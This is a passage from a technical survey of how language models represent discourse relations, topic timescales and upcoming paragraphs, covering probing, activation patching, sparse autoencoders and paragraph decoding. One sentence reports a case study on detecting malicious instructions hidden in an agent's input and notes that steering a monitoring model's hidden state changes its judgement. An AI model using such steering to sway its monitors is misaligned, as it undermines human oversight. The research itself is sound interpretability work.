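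The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators have labelled relations between pairs of spans, without joining them into a tree. They find the pairs by looking for discourse markers or neighbouring sentences, as Prasad, Webber and Joshi explain in *Reflections on the Penn Discourse TreeBank, Comparable Corpora, and Complementary Annotation*. Each label has up to three levels, such as Contingency, Cause and Reason. The second version of the PDTB has over 40,600 relations, and the third added 13,000, according to the ISLRN catalogue entry *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*.

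The volcano passage contains both marked and unmarked relations:

| First span | Second span | Relation | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash covered the roofs | the wind blew from the north | Cause | because |
| The first paragraph, or part of it | few residents held insurance | Contrast | However |
| few residents held insurance | Most insurers had stopped offering policies | Cause | None |
| Most insurers had stopped offering policies | claims rose | Time | after |

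The schemes differ most on "However". An RST annotator could use it to join the whole second paragraph to the whole first one. A PDTB annotator would choose two spans without specifying how their relation fits into the rest of the text. A marker can also leave part of the relation unstated. In the last row, "after" gives only the order of events, but readers will infer that the claims were also the cause.

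### How often writers mark a relation

Markers can connect clauses within a sentence or connect one sentence to another. "Because" usually joins two clauses of one sentence, while "however" usually links a sentence to an earlier one. Some markers, such as "but", do both. More than 2,100 sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* collection open with "But".

About half of the relations in the PDTB have a marker. In *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019) used 16,754 marked and 14,689 unmarked relations from it, so 53% of their sample was marked. The share in whole documents is probably lower, because these counts exclude relations signalled by other wording, such as "the reason was", and because the PDTB had a significant gap in its coverage of unmarked relations across paragraph breaks (Prasad, Forbes Riley and Lee,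 2017, *Towards Full Text Shallow Discourse Relation Annotation*).

### What a marker changes

A model might predict different words after "The volcano erupted. However," than after "The volcano erupted. Therefore,". For example, it might give "nobody" a probability of 1/64 (a surprisal of 6 bits) after "However" and 1/4096 (12 bits) after "Therefore". It might give "the" the same probability after both, in which case the difference appears later, when "the town" is followed by "escaped damage" in the "However" text and "was evacuated" in the "Therefore" text.

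A table of words that often follow "However" could produce part of this difference, but it would ignore the first sentence. After "The volcano stayed quiet. However," the text is likely to say that residents left, which would be the expected result of an eruption. A model that uses the relation therefore has to combine the marker with the preceding text.

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, tested this with sentences that have a gap for "able" or "unable". In a sentence like "They studied hard, so they were ___ to pass", the answer is "able". If "yet" replaces "so", the answer is "unable". The answers are reversed if the first clause says that someone breaks rules, and adding "not" reverses them again, so the connecting word alone can't determine the answer. Without worked examples, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.96 (1 is perfect), and Mistral with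 7 billion had 0.80.

The study then used activation patching between sentences that differed only in the marker ("so" or "yet"). Copying the hidden state at the marker changed Llama's answer only when done in the early and middle layers. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt began to reverse the answer at about layer 15 of 32. This suggests that the model uses the marker in early layers and passes the result to the last token, where it answers.

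The experiment partly meets test 4, because altering a marker's hidden state changes the output as predicted. But it doesn't show that the state represents a relation separately from the word. Because "so" always signals cause in these sentences and "yet" always signals contrast, a state that recorded only the word could have the same effect. The experiment also covers only relations within a single sentence.

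The models could also rely on knowing that study helps people pass exams. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) prevented this by using invented words. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" supports the same conclusion. The test has 8,880 two-choice questions covering 41 markers, so guessing would score 50%.

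Thirteen of the 17 models beat chance by at least 5 points on causal markers, but all were at chance on markers of concession, such as "although" and "however". A model trained to reason step by step scored above 75% on causal markers but did no better than the others on concession. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, larger models did much better, although concession markers remained the hardest. Some of the models' apparent understanding of "although" may therefore come from knowledge about the things it connects. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

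### Early probes

The first broad probing studies used models that are now old. Chen and colleagues converted each sentence or EDU into a vector and trained linear probes to predict the relation between two of them. For marked relations in the PDTB, they deleted the marker first. For RST, they averaged the EDU vectors within each of two neighbouring spans and predicted the relation between the spans. The table gives percentage accuracies.

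| Source of the vectors | PDTB, marker deleted (12 labels) | PDTB, unmarked (11 labels) | RST (18 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 37.3 | 38.8 | 52.3 |
| Skip-thought, trained to predict neighbouring sentences | 39.3 | 40.2 | 59.7 |
| BERT-Large | 44.3 | 43.6 | 59.1 |

BERT-Large scored only 5 to 7 points higher than InferSent on the PDTB, and slightly lower than Skip-thought on RST. The models encoded each sentence separately, so the vectors could not record how one sentence related to the other. The probe had to infer the relation from the content of both sentences, so the scores mainly measure how strongly that content suggests a relation.

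*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) compared seven models on seven tasks, most of which had versions in English, Chinese, German and Spanish. The tasks included choosing the right marker, naming an RST relation and identifying its nucleus. RoBERTa and the first half of BART, a model that reads a whole text before rewriting it, did best overall. GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, did worse. For BERT, the best layers for each task were largely the same in all four languages.

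### One set of labels for 13 languages

In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) probed 23 more recent models on 224,281 relations in 13 languages. The data came from four annotation schemes, including RST and the PDTB, which often have different names for the same relation, so they mapped all the names onto 17 shared labels. For example, RST's Restatement and the PDTB's Equivalence both became Reformulation, while Contrast and Concession became Adversative.

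Their probe reads attention scores instead of hidden states. An attention component consists of several heads, each of which computes its own scores for how strongly a token draws on each earlier token. The method has four steps:

1. Run the document through the model, up to 4,000 tokens at a time.
2. For every head, record three numbers: the highest score within the first span, the highest within the second, and the highest between the two.
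3. Join the numbers from all heads into one vector. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, however long the spans are.
4. Train a small two-layer network to predict the relation from this vector.

Eichin and colleagues chose attention because a model can't relate two spans without it, though taking the maximum discards which tokens attended to which. The probes' average accuracies across the datasets were as follows:

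| Probed model or comparison system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Aya-23, 35 billion parameters | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 56.1% |
| Phi-4, 14.7 billion, trained mainly on English | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 49.1% |
| BLOOM, 7 billion | 43.8% |
| DisCoDisCo, a specialised classifier, trained on all datasets together | 47.9% |
| DisCoDisCo, trained separately for each dataset | 65.7% |

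Larger models usually did better, but training in many languages also helped, since Aya-23 beat models twice its size. For Aya-23, using only the scores between the two spans gave 53.7%, so most of the useful information was between the spans rather than inside either one.

The probe's accuracy on Aya-23 rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off at around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell by 5 to 10% for the Germanic and Romance languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai, though it recovered for Turkish and Thai in the final layers. Adversative relations and Enablement, in which one action has another as its purpose, were the easiest to identify, and accuracy on them peaked at around layers 10 to 20. Accuracy on Evaluation and Explanation was low in every layer. The probe often confused Elaboration, the most frequent label, with Explanation and with Framing, which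 gives background.

A probe trained only on English scored 45% to 49% on French, Portuguese and Spanish, so the attention patterns are not specific to English words, though a multilingual model may also treat "because" and "porque" alike. The results do not meet test 1, because Eichin and colleagues did not compare the probes with a predictor that uses only surface cues such as markers. DisCoDisCo does not count as one, because it is built on a pretrained language model. They also did not run the interventions on the models that test 4 requires.

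### Finding the components that use a marker

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, did intervene. Relations are difficult to test this way because a model can continue a text in countless ways, so they designed a completion task with two possible answers:

1. Take a pair of spans with a known relation, such as "Bob is hungry" and "he goes to the canteen", linked by "so".
2. Choose a marker for a different relation, such as "but", and have GPT-4o-mini write an ending that fits it: "the canteen is closed".
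3. Show the model both endings and the start of the text with one of the markers, and compare the scores it gives the endings.

Only the marker differs between the two versions of the prompt. Miao and Kan looked for connections between components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that change the answer when they carry the signal from the "so" prompt into the run on the "but" prompt. Testing each connection separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects of all of them together:

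effect of a connection ≈ (signal with "so" − signal with "but") · gradient

The gradient shows how much a small change in the signal would alter the model's preference between the endings. The connections with the largest estimated effects form the circuit for that relation. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's preference that it restores. For example, if the full model prefers the "so" ending by 7 points and patching the circuit into the "but" run produces a 6.3-point preference, faithfulness is 90%.

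In GPT-2 medium, about 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, gave roughly 90% faithfulness for most of the 13 Penn Discourse Treebank relations. Randomly chosen connections had almost no effect until there were more than 1,000. A circuit from a different task, working out which person receives something, levelled off at about 50%, so part of the effect may come from skills that have little to do with discourse.

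Any two circuits for different relations also shared 80 to 120 of their 200 connections, and a larger overlap didn't mean that one circuit worked better for the other's relation. This makes it unclear how far the circuits represent separate relations.

Miao and Kan then applied the PDTB circuits to RST, to a newer PDTB-style collection covering more genres, and to a third scheme, SDRT, using chat from an online board game. With about 200 connections, these circuits worked nearly as well as circuits found on each new dataset. SDRT was the hardest, with only 50% faithfulness at 100 connections.

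This transfer is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it seems. Miao and Kan matched each RST and SDRT relation to a PDTB relation and used that relation's marker, even where the original text had none, so the markers were largely the same across datasets even though the texts differed. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to include negation or signs of contrast in endings after markers such as "but". A model could therefore learn to pair "but" with negative wording and pay little attention to the first span. This concern is reduced somewhat because circuits behaved similarly on 65 endings that Miao wrote by hand.

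A more serious limitation is that GPT-2 couldn't do the task without being trained on it. After learning only the format, it chose correctly 46% of the time with the original marker and 58% with the new one (guessing would give 50%). Training on the task itself raised both to 80%. The circuits partly meet test 4, because patching them changes the answer as predicted, but they may reflect what GPT-2 learned from this extra training more than what it learned from ordinary text.

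### Does a probe read the relation or only the marker?

If probes mainly recognise markers, they should do worse when there is no marker. In *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) probed BERT, BART and GPT-2 using 19 labels from the PDTB. In all three models, the probes were much less accurate on unmarked relations than on marked ones.

In BART, they also probed the hidden states of the marker separately from those of the two spans it connects. Before layer 11 of 12, the marker's states alone gave higher accuracy than those of the whole text. At layer 11, the spans gave higher accuracy than the marker, but this doesn't show that they reveal the relation on their own, because BART had read the marker when it computed their hidden states. In GPT-2, accuracy was highest in the first layer and then declined. A probe that relied on recognising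 words would show this pattern, since the first layer has done little to combine words into anything more abstract.

Unmarked relations may be harder, since even annotators have to infer them. Deleting the marker from marked relations gives a fairer comparison, and this made them about as hard for BERT-Large as unmarked ones. Marked relations therefore seem to be easier mostly because of the marker.

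Eichin and colleagues left markers in the text and did not report results for unmarked relations separately. Their Thai data contains only marked relations, and the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Aya-Expanse scored 76.4% on it, compared with an average of 53.8% across all datasets. The Thai data is also fairly large and consists only of news, so markers may not explain the whole difference. The probe on Aya-23 was best at identifying Adversative relations and Enablement, which often have clear markers such as "but" and "in order to".

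The most important gap in the evidence is unmarked relations in recent models. A good test would train a probe on marked relations, apply it to unmarked ones with the same labels, and compare it with a predictor that sees only the text. Another test could use ambiguous markers such as "since", which can signal time or cause, so a probe that tells the two uses apart must use more than the word. Both patching studies used sentences with markers. For test 4, researchers could instead intervene after "few residents held insurance" and see whether an explanation becomes a less likely continuation.

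### Relations between neighbours and the tree over a text

Nearly all of this evidence concerns links between two given spans. Chen et al., Koto et al. and Eichin et al. all used labels from RST trees, but gave the probe the spans to compare. Some spans contain several sentences, so the probes did more than label links between neighbouring sentences. But the annotators had already decided which spans belong together, which is the main difficulty in building a tree.

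Tasks that need more context gave weaker results. Koto and colleagues shuffled three to seven sentences and trained probes to put them back in order. The correlation between the predicted and true order reached only about 0.4 in the best models, and it fell as the number of sentences grew. By contrast, most models chose the correct next sentence from four options at least 80% of the time. The largest of these models had about 120 million parameters, so the results show little about larger ones.

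The structural probe rebuilds grammatical trees from distances between words, and researchers could adapt it to rebuild RST trees from distances between EDUs. The baseline should be a tree made from punctuation, paragraph breaks and the order of the EDUs. In the volcano passage, "By evening the lava had reached the harbour" and "few residents held insurance" are next to each other in the text but far apart in a tree that groups each paragraph first. If a probe recovered this distance without the paragraph break, that would be much better evidence that the model encodes a tree than correct labels for given pairs of EDUs.

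A single tree may also be the wrong structure to probe for. *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) extends RST with links that cut across the tree and allows several relations to hold at once. A model might represent such a network of relations and still score poorly on a probe trained to find a tree.

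## Do models separate fast-changing from slow-changing information?

Language models' hidden states mix information that changes at almost every token, such as part of speech, with information that lasts for a whole passage, such as its topic. Researchers can partly separate the two, but features change at a continuous range of speeds, with no gap between sentence-length and paragraph-length features. The slow features seem to follow the topic rather than paragraph breaks.

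### Splitting a neuron's activity into waves

An early method came from signal processing. Tamkin and colleagues followed single neurons in BERT, each of which is one number in the hidden state, through a text of N tokens. They rewrote each neuron's values x(0), x(1) and so on as a sum of cosine waves, using the discrete cosine transform:

f(k) = Σₙ x(n) cos[π(n + ½)k/N]

The weight f(k) measures how closely the neuron's activity matches wave k. Wave 0 is flat and captures the average, while higher-numbered waves rise and fall faster. Around their average of 2, the values 3, 1, 3, 1 consist mostly of fast waves, and the values 3, 3, 1, 1 mostly of slow ones. To filter a neuron, Tamkin and colleagues set the weights outside a chosen band to zero and turned the remaining waves back into a sequence. Keeping only wave 0 would turn both examples into 2, 2, 2, 2.

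They divided the waves for a 512-token text into five bands:

| Intended scale | Waves (k) | Tokens per cycle, as published | Tokens per cycle, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| Clause | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| Sentence | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Paragraph | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 |
| Document | 0–1 | Over 256 | 1,024, or constant |

The published lengths are too short. Wave k completes a cycle every 2N/k tokens, so wave 8 takes 128 tokens, not 32. Half a cycle is a fairer match for one unit, but even that lasts 16 to 57 tokens in the "sentence" band, long enough for a short paragraph. The error affects the names of the bands but not the experiments that used them.

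Tamkin and colleagues trained probes on the filtered hidden states. Of the bands, the fastest was best for predicting part of speech, though it did worse than the unfiltered states. The middle band was best for dialogue acts, such as apologising or hedging, and did about as well as the unfiltered states. The slowest band was best for a document's topic and did much better than the unfiltered states.

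The filter probably explains much of the topic result. With only waves 0 and 1 left, every token's state is close to an average over the whole text, so a probe that reads one token gets evidence from all 512. The result shows that the topic signal is consistent enough to survive averaging, but not that BERT stores it separately.

Tamkin and colleagues also built the separation into BERT. They divided the neurons in the last layer into five groups, restricted each group to one frequency band, and continued training. They compared this model with a BERT that had the same extra training but no filters.

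| Probe accuracy | BERT | BERT with separated bands |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Dialogue acts | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The slow neurons again pool the whole text, which could explain the gain on topic. The researchers got better evidence by hiding 100 consecutive tokens. The model with separated bands gave the missing tokens higher probabilities, so it had learned to use distant context. These experiments show that a model can work with separated timescales, but they don't show that it separates them without being forced to.

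*Spectral Probing* (2022) removed the fixed bands and let each probe learn which frequencies to use. Probes for properties of single tokens used a broad range of frequencies, while those for topic and sentiment used almost the same low ones, so slow-changing information includes sentiment as well as topic.

### Units with short and long memories

Researchers can also measure timescales by how long a network retains information from earlier text. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) did this for an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from word to word. The paper compared each unit's activity in texts that began differently and then continued with the same words. A unit's timescale was the number of shared words it took for the difference in its activity to fall by half.

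About 70% of the 635 units had timescales under three words, and about 13% had timescales over seven. A unit already known to track syntax had a timescale of about seven words, which put it among the slowest tenth or so. Two units that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural had timescales of about three words. Grammar can therefore require a fairly long memory, so a slow unit doesn't necessarily track the topic.

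*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) connects this spread of timescales to the power-law decay in text. A unit that forgets at a constant rate loses information exponentially, but many units with different rates can together approximate a power law. This theory predicted the distribution of timescales in trained LSTMs, and LSTMs forced to follow that distribution performed better. Producing a smooth power law requires a continuous range of timescales rather than separate timescales for sentences and paragraphs.

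### Teaching features to stay on

A transformer's neurons are hard to interpret one by one, so recent work mostly uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An ordinary SAE processes one hidden state at a time:

1. Multiply the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, add a constant for each feature, and set negative results to zero. This gives an activation for every feature in the dictionary, which often has 16,384 of them.
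2. Keep only the largest activations, typically about 20 per token, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining activation by its feature's direction and add up the results to reconstruct the hidden state.
4. During training, adjust the weights and directions to reduce the squared reconstruction error.

Researchers then work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. At "lava" in the volcano passage, one feature might respond to volcanoes and another to nouns. An SAE can learn a feature for the topic because the hidden state includes information from earlier tokens, but its training doesn't reward that feature for staying active from one token to the next.

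Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, added such a reward. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and trained them to reconstruct the hidden state as well as they could on their own. The other 80% helped to reconstruct what was left. A contrastive loss then encouraged the high-level features to be similar for neighbouring tokens and different for tokens from other texts. For each token, its main term is

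loss = −ln[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)]

where s₁ is the similarity to the token just before it, and s₂ and the rest are similarities to tokens from other examples in the batch. With one other example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.37. If the same features were equally active everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The comparison with other texts therefore prevents the SAE from succeeding with features that never change.

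Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on hidden states from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Using tokens from exam questions, they probed the features for the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did much better than ordinary ones on the subject and the question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The separation was incomplete, because the high-level features carried about as much information about part of speech as the low-level ones.

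The results also depended on how the researchers defined "high-level". The table shows how three design changes affected probe accuracy for Pythia-160M. A value of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Change | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 50% of features high-level instead of 20% | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Compare each token with a random one from the previous 24 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
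| Replace the contrastive loss with a simple penalty for change | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

This makes the method useful for finding slow-changing information but poor evidence about how many timescales a model has, because Bhalla and colleagues chose to use two groups. They suggest that future versions could have separate groups for tokens, sentences, paragraphs and books, but researchers would be choosing those levels too.

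The high-level features affect what a model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with these features, the text changed subject and stayed more coherent than with ordinary SAE features, which often made the model repeat tokens when the steering was strong. This partly meets test 4 for topics. The researchers did not test whether the high-level features affect where paragraphs end.

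### Predictable and new information

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) splits each hidden state into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder, called the novel part. An attention component computes the predictable part by combining information from those tokens, and an ordinary SAE encodes the novel part. This split suits hidden states well, because up to 80% of the variation in one could be expressed with the hidden states of the 500 tokens before it.

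To check whether the predictable part changes slowly, they used a Fourier transform, which also rewrites a sequence as waves. They split the waves in the hidden states into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy, then measured how similar each half was to the SAE codes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
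| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, but the method partly creates it, because a weighted average over many earlier tokens tends to change slowly in any text.

Lubana and colleagues also looked for boundaries in 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clearly separate events. The predictable part was much more similar between tokens in the same event than between tokens in different events. When the researchers added noise to the hidden states, small blocks of similar tokens merged into larger ones, which suggests that events contain smaller events. However, tokens in the same event are also closer together in the text on average, so a signal that drifted at a steady rate would show some of the same difference. This is why test 3 requires comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances.

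The predictable, slow-changing part of a hidden state can include grammatical information that builds up over a sentence, as well as topic. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, this part's pattern of similarities fitted the correct grammatical reading, while an ordinary SAE's fitted the misleading one.

The balance also depends on the layer. The predictable part dominated in the middle layers of the two models that Lubana and colleagues tested, but the novel part dominated in a late layer of Llama. They suggest that late layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need. *Fourier Transformer* (2023), by contrast, reports that the share of the hidden states' energy in slow waves grows in deeper layers. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

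### A timescale for every feature

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) learned a timescale for each feature during training. They first checked whether ordinary SAE features persist. When a feature was active at one token, they measured how far later hidden states still pointed in its direction, compared with its average level. A score of 1 means the whole increase above average remained, and 0 means it had disappeared.

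In ordinary documents, the typical score fell with distance roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.32. As a control, Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the connections between them. The exponent rose to between 0.87 and 0.92. Doubling the distance left about 80% of the score in ordinary documents and only about 54% in the control.

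The control shows that much of the persistence comes from continuity between sentences. It can't show whether paragraphs matter, because shuffling sentences breaks up both paragraphs and documents. Shuffling whole paragraphs between documents would separate the two effects. Some of the persistence may also come directly from the text, since a document about volcanoes keeps mentioning lava, which keeps activating the same features.

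A Persistent SAE gives each feature a state, h, that carries over from token to token:

h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t

Here a_t is the feature's activation at the current token, which is sparse as in an ordinary SAE. The SAE reconstructs the hidden state from h. Training raises λ if carrying the state forward helps reconstruct later hidden states, and lowers it otherwise.

Suppose a feature with λ = 0.9 activates with strength 1 at "lava" and then stays off. Its state is 0.1 at "lava", 0.09 at the next token and 0.081 at the one after. The state halves every ln(½)/ln(λ) tokens. The table gives this half-life for different values of λ, including some that Luo and colleagues' SAEs learned.

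| λ | Half-life in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.3 | Median feature, Pythia-160M |
| 0.44 | 0.8 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M |
| 0.9 | 7 | For comparison |
| 0.92 | 8 | Slowest published example, Gemma-2-2B |
| 0.99 | 69 | For comparison |
| 0.999 | 693 | Highest value the design allows |

Most features lose more than half of their state within one token. The published examples of slow features in Gemma-2-2B have half-lives of about 3 to 8 tokens, which is shorter than many sentences. They are slow only relative to other features, and no published example keeps its state for the length of a paragraph.

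The learned values of λ are fairly robust. In Pythia-160M, five different starting points gave medians between 0.134 and 0.142, and training on sequences of 32 or 512 tokens made little difference. Larger models had slower features, with the median rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. In every model, the values covered a broad range. Luo and colleagues call the top 1% slow and the bottom 50% fast, but they say that λ varies continuously. Separate sets of features for sentences and paragraphs might produce clusters of values, although variation in the lengths of sentences and paragraphs could blur them.

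Luo and colleagues also trained their own Temporal SAEs and found that the high-level and low-level groups did not clearly differ in persistence. In Pythia-160M, the high-level features changed more between neighbouring tokens than the low-level ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues reported. Dividing features in advance therefore doesn't reliably produce a slow group and a fast group.

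### Tracking the subject

To test what slow features contain, Luo and colleagues joined passages from exam questions on five subjects, such as astronomy and European history. They then used a linear probe to identify the current subject at each token. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. Probe scores are AUC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction is the share of the hidden states' variation that the SAE captured.

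| Features given to the probe | Reconstruction | Score with 1% of features | Score with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random selection | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9, random selection | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random selection | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features, about 164 of them, did almost as well as the whole dictionary, even though training never used subject labels. Using those labels to choose features worked only slightly better.

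However, the much simpler method of averaging an ordinary SAE's features over recent tokens scored highest, at 0.91, although it reconstructed the hidden states badly. Information about the subject is therefore spread across many features, and averaging makes it easier to read. The Persistent SAE's main advantage is concentrating this information in a few features without harming reconstruction.

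The averaging also creates much of the slow features' stability. Before averaging, their activations in Gemma-2-2B changed more between neighbouring tokens than those of an ordinary SAE (0.263 against 0.14, where lower is smoother). After averaging, their score was 0.034. In a sequence of four sentences on different subjects, the similarity between averaged states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, compared with a difference of 0.03 for the activations.

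With such short half-lives, the SAE's own memory can't retain a subject for long. A state with λ = 0.92 keeps only about 0.02% of its value after 100 tokens. To track a subject for longer, slow features have to keep reactivating, either because the text keeps mentioning the subject or because the model's hidden states still contain it. The experiment doesn't show which, because it had no text-only baseline. A predictor that counted topical vocabulary in the last 50 tokens might also identify the subject, so the result does not meet test 1.

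Slow features activated more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features did so at nouns. This fits the evidence that punctuation tokens carry a lot of context, but the analysis grouped commas with full stops, so it can't show whether slow features respond specifically to the ends of sentences.

In a case study on detecting malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input, the evidence stayed readable for longer in slow features than in fast ones. Pushing a monitoring model's hidden state along the slow features' directions also changed the model's judgement.

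### Features for whole stretches of text

Another approach is to give the SAE more text at once. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the average hidden state of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens, using the model Qwen3.5-9B. They took pairs of neighbouring chunks and ran the model on each one separately, so neither could draw on the other. They compared three designs:

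- **Mean-Chunk** reconstructs the chunk's own average.
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both.

Learning about topic helps Cross-Chunk most directly. The exact words of one chunk are little help in predicting the exact words of the next, but the chunks' shared subject helps predict both. Style and document type would help too, so Cross-Chunk's features aren't necessarily topical.

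In a random sample of 1,000 features, a blinded judge found that 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represented a consistent concept that no simple surface pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% of an ordinary SAE's features. After the researchers removed telltale words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk detected 66% of passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, while an ordinary SAE and a Temporal SAE each detected under 5%.

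Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document. It ranked the correct partner among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. The paired passages shared very few words, so word matching can't explain this result. Cross-Chunk features were also the most likely to be active in both chunks of a neighbouring pair, after subtracting the rate for pairs from different documents.

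These results show that hidden states contain information shared across long stretches of text, but not that models divide text into such stretches. Wang and colleagues chose the chunk lengths themselves, without regard to sentences or paragraphs. The volcano passage would fit into a 64-token chunk, which would average the eruption and the insurance problem together. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a more natural unit, one speaker's turn in a dialogue, but the researchers again supply the boundaries.

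### Topic changes and paragraph breaks

A feature that tracks the topic should stay active across a paragraph break if the topic continues. Topics may often continue across breaks, since Hearst's readers saw no change of topic at most of them. In the volcano passage, a feature for eruptions might switch off at "However", but the change of subject alone would explain that.

One of Luo and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of a change of subject from the effect of a document boundary. For each feature, they found the eight others that most often activated near it. They then followed a passage with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. These eight features were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Both versions had the same kind of boundary, so the difference must come from the subject.

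The update rule of a Persistent SAE can't detect boundaries by itself either, because a feature forgets at the same rate inside a clause as at a paragraph break. Its state can change abruptly only if its activations do. An SAE in which λ varied from token to token might show whether forgetting speeds up at particular boundaries, as it tends to in Mamba.

Together, these studies partly meet test 2, because they separate much of the information about topic from information about individual words. They don't separate sentences from paragraphs, which the test also requires. To meet test 3 for paragraphs, a slow feature would have to change at paragraph breaks where the topic continues, and stay the same when the topic changes in the middle of a paragraph.

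## Does a model hold the next paragraph before writing it?

At a paragraph break, a language model's hidden states already carry information about the subject of the next paragraph. In the largest experiment, text decoded from the hidden states at the break alone was about as close to the real paragraph as text from a model given the paragraph's first five tokens. This doesn't show that the model planned the paragraph, because the prompts listed the topics to cover.

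### Copying a paragraph break into an empty prompt

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, tested what a model writes when the hidden states at a paragraph break are all it has to go on. They used Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

1. Ask the model to write about one topic and then another. Save the hidden states at the double line break between the two paragraphs.
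2. Give a fresh copy of the model a prompt that contains only a start-of-text marker and a double line break.
3. In every layer, replace the hidden state at that double line break with the saved one.
4. Let the copy write, and compare the result with the original second paragraph.

For the comparison, an embedding model turned each text into a vector that reflects its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. The table gives the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over 1,000 texts on 20 pairs of topics.

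| What the fresh copy received | Distance from the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.973 |
| Empty prompt and the paragraph's first token | 0.616 |
| Empty prompt and the paragraph's first two tokens | 0.303 |
| Hidden states from the paragraph break | 0.214 |

The rows with real tokens make the comparison fairer. The final layer's state directly determines the next token, so the transfer already gives the copy its first token. The transferred states did better than even two real tokens, so they contained more than the next word.

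The method worked less well in informal trials with more complex topics. States from the break before a paragraph on alternative energy storage produced paragraphs on solar and wind power. States from before a paragraph on recent findings in astrophysics produced paragraphs on recent advances in artificial intelligence, which kept the idea of recent progress but changed the field.

The original prompts named both topics, so the model didn't have to choose the second one at the break. Its attention components only had to bring in information from the prompt.

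### Decoding more varied paragraphs

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, used a wider range of texts. Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to a million articles, news items and other pieces from prompts that gave a title and a rough list of topics. The researchers then tried to recover each paragraph from the double line break before it, using two decoders:

- **Continuation decoder:** This repeats the 2024 transfer and lets the copy write up to 128 tokens. It needs no training.
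- **Autoencoder decoder:** This relies on SONAR, a pair of networks. One turns a short passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the other turns the vector back into text. A linear probe learns to predict the next paragraph's vector from the outputs of the attention and MLP components in Llama's last 12 layers, and SONAR converts the prediction into text.

They compared these with an empty prompt and with prompts containing the first few tokens of the real paragraph. As an upper limit, they gave Llama all the earlier text and let it write the paragraph again. They also encoded and decoded the real paragraph with SONAR to see how much information the autoencoder itself loses.

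*ParaScopes* measured similarity and also used GPT-4o-mini to score how well the subject and details matched. A longer account on the forum LessWrong, also titled *ParaScopes*, gives the subject score for five tokens.

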